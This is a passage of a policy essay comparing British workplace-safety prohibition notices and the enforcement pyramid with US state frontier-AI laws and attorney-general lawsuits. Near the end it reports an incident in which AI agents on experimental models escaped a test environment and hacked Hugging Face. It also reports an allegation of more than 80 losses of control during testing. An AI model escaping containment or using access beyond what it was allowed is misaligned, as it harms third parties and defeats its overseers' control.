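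It is less clear how Rotary's case would be decided today. The next day's test showed that there was no danger if the danger in question was that the conductors might be live, but Collins thought the test would be irrelevant if the danger was that Rotary had no system for proving them dead. An inspector who expects a hazard to be hard to measure might prefer to base a notice on the missing system, but a tribunal following *Chevron* could reply that bad record-keeping alone cannot injure anyone.

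This uncertainty would matter a great deal for AI. A strength test can settle whether a stair would have held a person's weight, but many of the dangers that people attribute to frontier models have no accepted test of that kind. A tribunal might therefore know little more after a year than the official did at the start. The result would then depend on who has to prove the case, which under the 1974 Act is the inspector.

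### Appeals that overlap with prosecutions

A prohibition notice can also lead to a criminal case. In February 2019 the inspector Sharon Boyd served two notices on Shiva Ltd, which was refurbishing the front of its building in London. Workers were using a suspended cradle that the company had made, and Boyd thought it might collapse or somebody might fall while assembling it. Shiva appealed. In August 2020, before the tribunal's main hearing, HSE told the company that it intended to prosecute Shiva and its managing director, Russell Gray. The possible charges included ignoring the notices.

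Shiva asked the tribunal to put its appeal on hold. Gray argued that the appeal would force the company to reveal its defence, and would let HSE test its evidence and correct its mistakes before framing the charges. He added that a delay would not harm HSE because the notices would stay in force. The tribunal refused, and Howell upheld the refusal in the High Court in February 2021.

Howell held that a company in this position has to show a real risk of substantial prejudice that may lead to injustice, and Shiva had not identified any. Shiva did not have to give evidence at the tribunal, because the burden of proof was on Boyd, and inspectors can in any case require people to produce documents and answer questions. Howell also thought the appeal should normally come before a trial for defying a notice. Otherwise a criminal court might convict someone of defying a notice that a tribunal then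 found should never have been issued.

HSE's guide, by contrast, allows inspectors to ask a tribunal to put an appeal on hold until after a prosecution. The guide states that this poses "no difficulty" for a prohibition notice, because the ban continues in the meantime. That is true for safety, but a business with a good case stays under the ban for longer, so Howell's approach seems fairer.

### Who pays for a mistaken stop

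A wrong notice can cost a business little or ruin it. Clancy Docwra resumed work in its trench after a day, but still took its appeal to a four-day hearing in May 2023. The trench was at most a metre deep and much wider than that, and the inspector had let a worker stand at its edge to measure it. HSE's own expert thought a collapse was unlikely. He said one could seriously injure a worker whose head was between the pipe and the side of the trench, but accepted that nobody needed to work in that position. The tribunal cancelled the notice.

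The company was probably thinking of its reputation. HSE told the Supreme Court in *Chevron* that businesses very commonly appeal to keep a notice off HSE's public register, where, as Collins noted, notices must remain for at least three years. HSE waits for the outcome of an appeal before registering a notice, and does not register it if the business wins. A successful appeal can therefore protect a company's reputation, but it does not repay the money the company lost by stopping, because section 24 gives the tribunal no power to award compensation. The tribunal can order either side to pay the other's legal costs. HSE warns inspectors that they may face a claim for costs if they withdraw a notice during an appeal, and the inspector in Ahmed's case asked for costs against him.

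Suing the inspector is unlikely to work either. LawTeacher's *Harris v Evans* (2018) describes an HSE inspector's 1993 visit to a business that offered bungee jumps from a mobile crane. The inspector made excessive demands, and the operators sued for negligence. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that the inspector was not liable to them even if he had been negligent, because his duty was to protect the public and he owed the business no duty of care.

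Two years earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in a similar dispute. The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) describes a council that had to pay damages after its officer threatened to close a guest house unless the owners carried out building works, many of which turned out to be unnecessary. The cases may differ because the officer made threats instead of issuing a formal order, so the owners had nothing to appeal against.

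In 2009 the House of Lords followed *Harris* in *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain and Another*. A health authority had applied to cancel a nursing home's registration without giving the owners notice or a chance to reply. The owners won their appeal, but by then the business was ruined. The judges harshly criticised the authority but held that it owed the owners no duty of care. Law Gazette's *Negligence* explains that they feared such a duty to businesses might inhibit officials from using powers meant to protect vulnerable people. According to the law report *Jain and Another v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009), the procedure appeared to breach the owners' rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the events took place before British courts could enforce those rights, so a business in the same position today might have a better claim.

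The fear of inhibiting officials is reasonable, since someone may die if an inspector hesitates over a dangerous trench. But the rule also gives inspectors little reason to consider what a stop will cost, particularly as the Court of Appeal has held that commercial harm is irrelevant to whether they should serve a notice. Black saw a safety advantage in this, because the prospect of an expensive ban encourages employers to keep good records and systems so that they can immediately show an inspector there is no serious risk.

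An appeal is the main protection for a business that an inspector has wrongly stopped, but appeals are slow. Clancy Docwra's hearing took place 11 months after the notice, Nemein's began after about 17 months, and the tribunal had scheduled Shiva's for almost two years after. The pandemic may explain some of the delay in the last two cases. A company that cannot trade under the ban may not survive that long, so it most needs a quick decision on whether to suspend the notice. Section 24 allows the tribunal to suspend the notice but contains no test for when it should.

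## The enforcement pyramid and the evidence for it

Inspectors have to choose between advice, notices and prosecution, and the best-known theory of how they should choose is responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, move to harsher measures if a business does not cooperate, and relax again once it does. Much of the book builds on practices that regulators already used, and British inspectors had been serving notices for about 17 years when it appeared. According to *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), a post on a regulation blog, the legal scholar Christine Parker credits the book with giving those practices "a language, a rationale, and a frame".

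Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, were trying to get past an old dispute about how to make companies obey the law. Most academics who studied regulation thought companies obey only when they fear punishment, while most regulators thought gentle persuasion was usually enough. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and he concluded that both sides were partly right. Managers often did expensive things simply because the law required them or because they cared about patients or miners, but at other times the same managers cut corners to save money.

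Firms that care only about money can exploit a regulator that only persuades. But if the regulator only punishes, it insults managers who were trying to do the right thing, and some of them stop trying. Punishment also takes a lot of resources. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

### The layers of the pyramid

Their solution was an enforcement pyramid. The example in the book has six layers, starting from the bottom:

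1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. criminal prosecution
5. a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The size of each layer of the pyramid represents how often the regulator uses it, and persuasion is the largest layer. Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than about which measures it contained, and they expected the layers to differ between industries.

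They drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them and steps in if the firm fails to enforce them. The top two levels are conventional regulation, the lower with punishment at the regulator's discretion and the higher with automatic punishment. An AI statute that made developers write safety plans, and let an official approve and enforce them, would be a form of enforced self-regulation.

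An improvement notice fits easily into the first pyramid, between a warning letter and a penalty. A prohibition notice is harder to place. Ayres and Braithwaite put a plant shutdown above criminal prosecution, but British inspectors order work to stop about five times as often as they prosecute. One reason is that a prohibition notice can be very narrow, closing a single trench, for example, rather than the whole construction company. It also requires no finding of guilt.

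### Why the top has to be credible

The book's central claim is that a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid makes persuasion work at the bottom. Firms listen to friendly advice if they know what the regulator could do next. Ayres and Braithwaite called the ideal regulator a "benign big gun". They took the phrase from research on 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for instance, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. The researchers could not tell whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest, so the finding shows only that agencies with enormous powers often use them sparingly.

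A severe sanction is of little use to a regulator that has no milder ones. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would tolerate this only for the most extraordinary offence, and the station knows it, so the regulator can do nothing about ordinary breaches. Similarly, when the law makes prison mandatory for drunk driving, many police officers decline to make an arrest.

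A regulator with several sanctions of increasing severity can nearly always find one that it could plausibly use. Ayres and Braithwaite mention the value of sanctions that do not require going to court. This is the best theoretical argument for improvement and prohibition notices, which give an inspector a way to respond to a breach that is too serious for a letter but not serious enough for a trial.

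Some regulators rely on bluff. The book draws on a study by the sociologist Keith Hawkins of British water pollution inspectors in the early 1980s, who could threaten polluters only with very small fines. Instead, the inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make each step towards prosecution look inevitable. This can work for a while, but Ayres and Braithwaite point out that it leaves a regulator vulnerable to any firm willing to call the bluff in court.

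### Tit-for-tat

Ayres and Braithwaite took their approach to deciding when to move up or down the pyramid from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. In Scholz's version, the firm can comply with the law or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or punitive.

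Suppose that the firm and the regulator each get 3 points when the firm complies and the regulator is flexible, and 1 point each when the firm evades and the regulator is punitive. If only one of them cooperates, by complying or being flexible, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round the firm should evade, because it gets 5 points instead of 3 if the regulator is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is punitive.

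The answer changes if they play ten rounds and the regulator uses tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then copying the firm's previous move. A firm that always complies gets 30 points. A firm that always evades gets 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If a firm evades once and then returns to compliance, the regulator punishes it for one round and then is flexible again.

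This works only if both sides expect to keep meeting. A corner shop that sees an inspector once in twenty years is close to playing a one-round game. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin pointed out in 1985 that a firm may also gain by haggling with the regulator even if it means to comply eventually, because every month of negotiation postpones the expense. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that penalties should grow as the firm holds out. The deadline in an improvement notice has a similar effect because delay beyond it is a crime, though a firm can still delay compliance by appealing.

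### A worked example

The advantage of a likely, moderate order over a rare, heavy punishment is easiest to see with an invented numerical example. The example leaves out the injuries themselves, the firm's reputation and any wish to obey the law.

A factory can install a safeguard for £100,000. If the regulator can only prosecute, a factory without the safeguard has a 2% chance of a £2 million fine. If the regulator can also serve notices, there is a 60% chance that an inspector will find that the safeguard is missing and order the factory to install it. The factory must then pay for the safeguard, plus £90,000 for lost production, rushed work and the inspector's fees. If it defies the notice, it has a 50% chance of a £500,000 fine.

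| What the factory does | Chance of the cost | Size of the cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the safeguard now | 100% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Waits, when the regulator can only prosecute | 2% | £2,000,000 | £40,000 |
| Waits, and obeys any notice | 60% | £190,000 | £114,000 |
| Defies a notice it has received | 50% | £500,000 | £250,000 |

If the factory faces only the threat of prosecution, it saves an average of £60,000 by ignoring the law, although the fine is 20 times the price of the safeguard. Notices make it cheaper to install the safeguard straight away, even though a factory that obeys them can lose at most £190,000, less than a tenth of that fine. A factory that has already received a notice will also obey it, since obeying costs £190,000 and defiance costs an average of £250,000. The threat of prosecution is still part of the reason it obeys, but the threat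 is much more credible at this stage because the inspector knows exactly what to check and when.

Parliament could in principle get the same result by raising the big fine above £5 million, but courts may be reluctant to impose such a fine, and a small company could not pay it.

The example also shows that deterrence depends heavily on the chance of an inspection. If the chance of a notice falls from 60% to 20%, waiting costs only £38,000 on average, and the factory will wait. HSE (2026) reports 14,927 proactive inspections in 2025/26, and Britain has well over a million employers. HSE concentrates on the riskier ones, but most firms still face a low chance of a visit in any given year. In ordinary industry, notices therefore probably improve safety mainly after an inspector has arrived, and deter little before that.

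### How often British inspectors use each layer

In 2024/25 HSE issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices, and completed 246 prosecutions. That is about 18 notices for every prosecution, which roughly fits the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The courts convicted in 96% of the cases and imposed fines of over £33 million, or around £140,000 per conviction. The average fine was £40 when the Robens committee complained about it, and inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

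These figures vary considerably from year to year. The law firm DAC Beachcroft puts the previous year's notices at about 7,000, so notices fell by more than a third in one year. The British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up but prosecutions down over past year* gives 361 prosecutions for 2018/19 and 216 for 2022/23, a drop of 40%. Prosecutions have since settled at around 250 a year. Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) gives 250 for the latest year, with £34.5 million in fines and a lower conviction rate of 88%.

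New Zealand has a similar system of notices and uses it far more. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) reports 4,595 improvement notices and 1,081 prohibition notices in 2025/26, from 12,880 workplace assessments. That is more notices than HSE issued in 2024/25, in a country with about a thirteenth of Britain's population. British local authorities also serve notices, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. How often officials use such powers seems to depend heavily on the regulator's policy, not just on what the law allows.

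### Objections to the pyramid

The theory's best-known critics, Baldwin and Black, object in *Really responsive regulation* (2008) that firms differ in ways the pyramid ignores and often misread the regulator's signals. A firm may break the law because it is badly run or because its competitors do, and a harsher penalty will not necessarily make it comply. It may also mistake a serious warning for a routine letter, or a prosecution for spite.

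Ayres and Braithwaite had partly anticipated this. They suggest offering expert advice to an incompetent firm and shutting down one that responds to neither persuasion nor penalties. This reasonably answers the point about differences between firms, but it does not address misreading. A well-drafted notice helps with that because it has to specify what is wrong and the deadline for fixing it.

However, a company can draw too narrow a lesson from even a clear notice. HSE took enforcement action against Duni Poppies, a manufacturer of paper napkins, over machine guarding in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021. A worker later lost two fingers and parts of two more in another machine that lacked a proper guard, and in November 2026 a court fined the company £80,000. The company may have treated each intervention as a complaint about one machine, when it needed to check all of them.

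The same history supports a different criticism, that persuasion turns into leniency. Many scholars who favoured punishment suspected that regulators talked about cooperation because industry had captured them, so that they served the firms they were supposed to control. Even an honest inspector may find it easier to write another letter than to prepare a court case. HSE served nine notices on Nofax Enterprises, five of them prohibition notices, before the case reached court in March 2025. The judge said that the risks had continued over a long period despite repeated visits, and that the company had failed to make any appropriate changes.

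Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that this is not tit-for-tat, because Scholz's regulator retaliates as soon as the firm stops cooperating and forgives only a firm that has changed its behaviour. But if inspectors find it hard to retaliate in practice, a theory that relies on retaliation will produce more leniency than it prescribes.

For AI, the most important objection concerns disasters. Scholz praised tit-for-tat because a regulator facing a persistent evader "gets stuck with the sucker payoff only once". A regulator can tolerate that once when the hazard is a missing guard rail, but not when it is a silo that can explode. In December 2020 an explosion killed four men at a Wessex Water sewage treatment works near Bristol. Seven weeks later HSE served an improvement notice that gave the company until 12 March 2021 to show that it had properly assessed the risks of fire and explosion.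 The company did not comply. In November 2026, more than five years after the deadline, it pleaded guilty to that offence and to two breaches of its general duties.

*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, a later article on the theory, describes enforcement under the pyramid as always beginning at the bottom. If regulators had to do that, the pyramid would be unsuitable for nuclear power stations or explosives factories. The usual reply is that starting at the bottom is only a presumption, and a regulator may start at the top if the danger is grave enough. This is consistent with the book's position that the best strategy depends on context. British law also works this way, since an inspector can serve an immediate prohibition notice on a first visit without giving any advice beforehand.

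The reply is right, but an inspector who starts at the top, with a ban, may lose some of the staff's help. Braithwaite noticed that inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned much more than those who arrived as police, because staff took them aside and told them where the problems were. The regulator also still has to recognise a grave danger before the first accident, however its sanctions are arranged.

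### Do regulators behave this way, and does it help?

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker tested the theory on Australian firms that had been investigated. They measured how each firm thought the regulator had reacted to it at each stage, and how the firm had reacted in turn. They found little evidence that the regulator practised tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better and no evidence that their attitudes improved.

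They also tested a gentler interpretation of the theory, based on restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm. The results showed the opposite pattern, with clearer evidence of better attitudes but none of better behaviour. Both results rely on firms' own accounts, and a firm that resents an investigation may not describe it fairly.

In related research, Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Businesses that merely feared the regulator managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes to compliance. This supports the idea of a benign big gun, but only a minority of businesses thought the regulator was responsive in that way. Together, the two studies suggest that the theory may be sound but that regulators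 seldom apply it.

There is better evidence on the simpler question of whether inspections prevent injuries. Ordinary records make this hard to judge because inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened or workers have complained. Inspected workplaces may therefore look more dangerous than others even if inspections work well. They may also seem to improve afterwards simply because a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a plan for a trial of American federal inspections, warns that standard comparisons can give highly inaccurate results.

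California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. A review by the US Department of Labor explains that the study compared how the two groups changed over time. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The study found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or drove firms out of business.

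This is the strongest single piece of evidence that a visit from an official makes a workplace safer, but it does not show which part of the visit was responsible. An inspector in California can cite an employer for a violation, which usually means a fine and a date for correcting the hazard. The benefit could have come from the order to correct the hazard, the fine, the inspector's advice or the manager's wish to avoid another inspection.

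Tompa and colleagues (2016) tried to separate some of these effects in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, which narrowed 11,947 search results to 43 studies. The studies were published between January 1990 and June 2013, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim*. The review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

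At face value, that counts against persuasion alone and gives the pyramid fair support. But inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so the workplaces with penalties had more to put right in the first place, which may explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether a British improvement notice should count as a penalty here, since it imposes no fine but forces the business to spend money.

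An earlier review for Cochrane, known for its strict standards of medical evidence, was more cautious. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013) concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term, by an uncertain amount, but not in the short term. It also called the effect of fines uncertain, and rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low. It probably differs from Tompa and colleagues on fines partly because they disagree about how good a study has to be to count.

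None of this research separates the effect of a notice from the effect of the inspection that led to it. National statistics are little help either, because inspectors visit so few workplaces each year that notices could be very effective there and barely affect the national total. HSE's notices fell by more than a third in 2024/25, and the following year deaths at work went from 128 to 126, while the estimated number of other injuries went from 680,000 to 688,000. It is reasonable to believe that inspections with consequences prevent some injuries, perhaps around a tenth of them at the workplaces concerned. The case for notices in particular still rests mainly on the theory and on inspectors' finding them practical.

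### Applying the pyramid to a few AI developers

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, which in some ways makes them better suited to the pyramid than ordinary employers. They would deal with the same officials repeatedly, as tit-for-tat requires. An official could also examine every major release, which would greatly change the calculation in the worked example. If the chance of an order is 95%, waiting is the worse choice once the order adds a little over £5,000 to the £100,000 cost of the safeguard. This assumes that the official can recognise the fault, which is much harder with a model than with a machine.

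The wealth of these companies weakens fines more than it weakens orders. A developer may skip a safety measure to release a model months before its rivals, and that lead could be worth far more than any likely fine. For offences so lucrative that no penalty would deter them, Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that the regulator make the firm unable to offend instead of trying to deter it. An order not to release the model does this directly, because it removes the advantage the developer hoped to gain.

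The most drastic orders might not be credible threats, though. Withdrawing a model that millions of people and businesses rely on would be at least as controversial as taking a television station off the air. An official whose only power was to order a withdrawal would rarely use it, and developers would know this. The official would need milder orders for ordinary faults, but American AI laws mostly lack them.

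Rich companies can also afford to fight. The water inspectors Hawkins studied could keep up their bluff because most polluters never tested it. An AI developer with excellent lawyers might well test a regulator's bluff, and in such a small industry every other developer would hear about the result immediately. A defeat would make the regulator's threats less credible to all of them, but winning one well-chosen case would make those threats more credible.

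The research on Australian agencies found that regulators were more likely to take a cooperative approach if they dealt with few companies, all in one industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that these conditions also favour capture and corruption. An AI regulator would probably meet all of them, since AI developers employ so many of the people who understand the technology.

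The usual safeguard is to rotate inspectors, but that loses the relationships that make cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to sue or prosecute if the regulator did not. Developers would probably object that this would expose trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and for frontier models the objection has some merit.

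The evidence on inspections is the hardest to apply to AI. Levine and his colleagues could detect a 9% reduction in injuries because they studied 818 workplaces and injuries are common. A regulator overseeing five or six developers would learn little from inspecting a random half of them and comparing them with the rest, and it could not wait for enough disasters to count. It might instead choose at random which releases to examine most closely, and count lesser faults such as failed safeguards or leaked data. Even then, it would have to assume that whatever reduces these faults also reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

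## Civil suits by attorneys general and what a court can order

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, require frontier developers to publish safety plans and follow them. None of them lets an official order a developer to correct or withdraw a dangerous model. Instead, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for a civil penalty, a fine that a court can impose without a criminal conviction. An attorney general who wants an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, has to rely on older laws.

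### Three similar laws

The main duties in all three laws fall on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that may miss some leading models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) came first, and the other two states copied much of it. It requires these developers to write a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and manage internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

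A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about the risks. The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and penalties, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
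|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
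| Injunction for the attorney general | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Officials in New York and Illinois will be able to impose one small penalty without going to court. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their owners and contact details. After a hearing, a new state office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has an almost identical rule. Although these rules resemble prohibitions, a developer can comply by filing the statement and paying its fees, however dangerous its model is.

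An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went much further. It prohibited deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Orrick, 2026). That was close to a general duty, and the attorney general could have asked for an injunction to enforce it. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), contains neither the prohibition nor the power to seek an injunction. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

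Each developer therefore decides for itself how much its framework promises. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its proposal for a federal law, that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. The laws also give companies a reason to promise little, because a company that promises more is easier to sue. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

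### How the penalties compare with revenue

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.37 million a day. The maximum penalty for a first violation is therefore less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company these duties cover.

A $1 million penalty is trivial for the leading developers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annual revenue rate had passed $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. At that rate, which is probably well below today's, OpenAI would earn $1 million in 26 minutes. The caps apply to each violation, so an attorney general could allege many, but a hundred violations at $1 million each would still cost OpenAI less than two days' revenue.

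Older consumer protection laws can be much more expensive to break. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other grounds. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion.

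### Where an injunction could come from

All three frontier AI laws preserve remedies available under other laws. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a breach of SB 53 might count as unlawful. New York's attorney general has a similar power against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently. No court appears to have decided whether either power covers breaches of a frontier AI law. If one does, a judge could order a developer to follow its own framework, but probably not to write a stricter one.

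SB 53 does let employees get an injunction quickly. If a developer punishes a safety worker for reporting a danger, the worker can ask a court for temporary protection, and only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. The legislature could have given a similar remedy to the Attorney General, who enforces the rest of the law, but it did not.

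Nobody appears to have sued for a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the unfair competition law and public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or obstruct the community. Public nuisance law is the closest thing California has to a general duty for AI developers, because it does not depend on what a company has promised.

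The case concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the incident generally has to involve catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

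### The stages of a suit

A suit usually begins with an investigation. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a group of states wrote to the company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in the letter that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

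A company can resist an attorney general's subpoena. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. California also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the general picture. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. An attorney general dissatisfied with a company's answers can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, but that is a separate dispute and takes time.

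The next step is the complaint, which sets out the allegations and what the state wants. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed one against OpenAI in their own state's courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also complain about agents that hacked other companies.

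The eight states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and better protect its users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI says it already has protections such as parental controls and break reminders. The suits were still pending in mid-November, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them. The complaints alone do not oblige OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

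OpenAI can next ask the judges to dismiss the cases. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. OpenAI would probably argue that federal law protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish. The Innovation Attorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that nobody knows whether this protection applies when the platform is the author. OpenAI could also invoke freedom of speech.

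If the court does not dismiss the case, the two sides begin discovery, in which they demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. This is often the longest stage, but it could reveal far more about a developer than an inspector would learn in one visit. A trial follows unless the parties settle, and the state normally has to prove that its account is more likely than not to be true. The loser can then appeal.

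The states' litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how long civil suits can take. Forty-two attorneys general took part when it began in 2023. Meta settled in August 2026, while a trial was under way, and agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

### The fast route

An attorney general who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided. In an emergency, a judge can first grant a temporary restraining order, sometimes without hearing the other side. In California, the judge must then normally hear the request for a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason for delay.

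The US Supreme Court set out the test for federal courts in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. State courts have their own versions, and in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court made the test easier for public authorities to meet. If a law specifically provides for injunctions, and the authority shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The unfair competition law has such a provision, but SB 53 does not, so an attorney general who relied on SB 53 alone might lose this advantage.

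This is a harder test than a British inspector has to meet before serving a prohibition notice. An attorney general has to persuade a judge first, and usually has to show a probable breach of the law as well as a danger. A developer can also argue that an incident is over and will not recur. California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control helps to counter that argument because it suggests a pattern.

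Courts can act quickly if the dispute is mainly about law. In September 2024 a maker of parody videos challenged California's new restrictions on deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge suspended most of them 15 days later. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites this as one of two cases in which federal courts blocked such laws because they might suppress satire and parody. The judge could decide the case largely by reading the statute, whereas a judge asked to halt a frontier model would have to weigh conflicting expert testimony on how dangerous it was.

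A closer comparison is California's case against Uber and Lyft. The state and three cities sued in May 2020 under the unfair competition law, in the same San Francisco court where California has now sued OpenAI. They accused the companies of wrongly treating drivers as independent contractors. They requested a preliminary injunction in June, and the judge granted it on 10 August, about three months after the complaint. Both companies warned that they might have to suspend their services in the state. An appeal court put the order on hold on 20 August and upheld it in October, but in November voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, and the injunction never took effect.

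In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something, much as an appeal suspends a British improvement notice. It does not automatically suspend an injunction that only forbids something, and the same is true of a British prohibition notice. Many orders to an AI developer could fall into either category. For example, an order not to test a model without better isolation sounds like a ban, but the developer could argue that it really requires building a better test environment.

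### Is a suit all or nothing?

One objection to civil suits is that an attorney general must either leave a developer alone or begin a long and expensive case. This is largely true of penalties under the three frontier AI laws. A penalty comes after the violation, and often after the harm. Cases also take a lot of work to prepare. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides the attorney general, and they filed it almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. No attorney general could prepare a case like that for every missing safeguard, whereas HSE issues thousands of notices a year.

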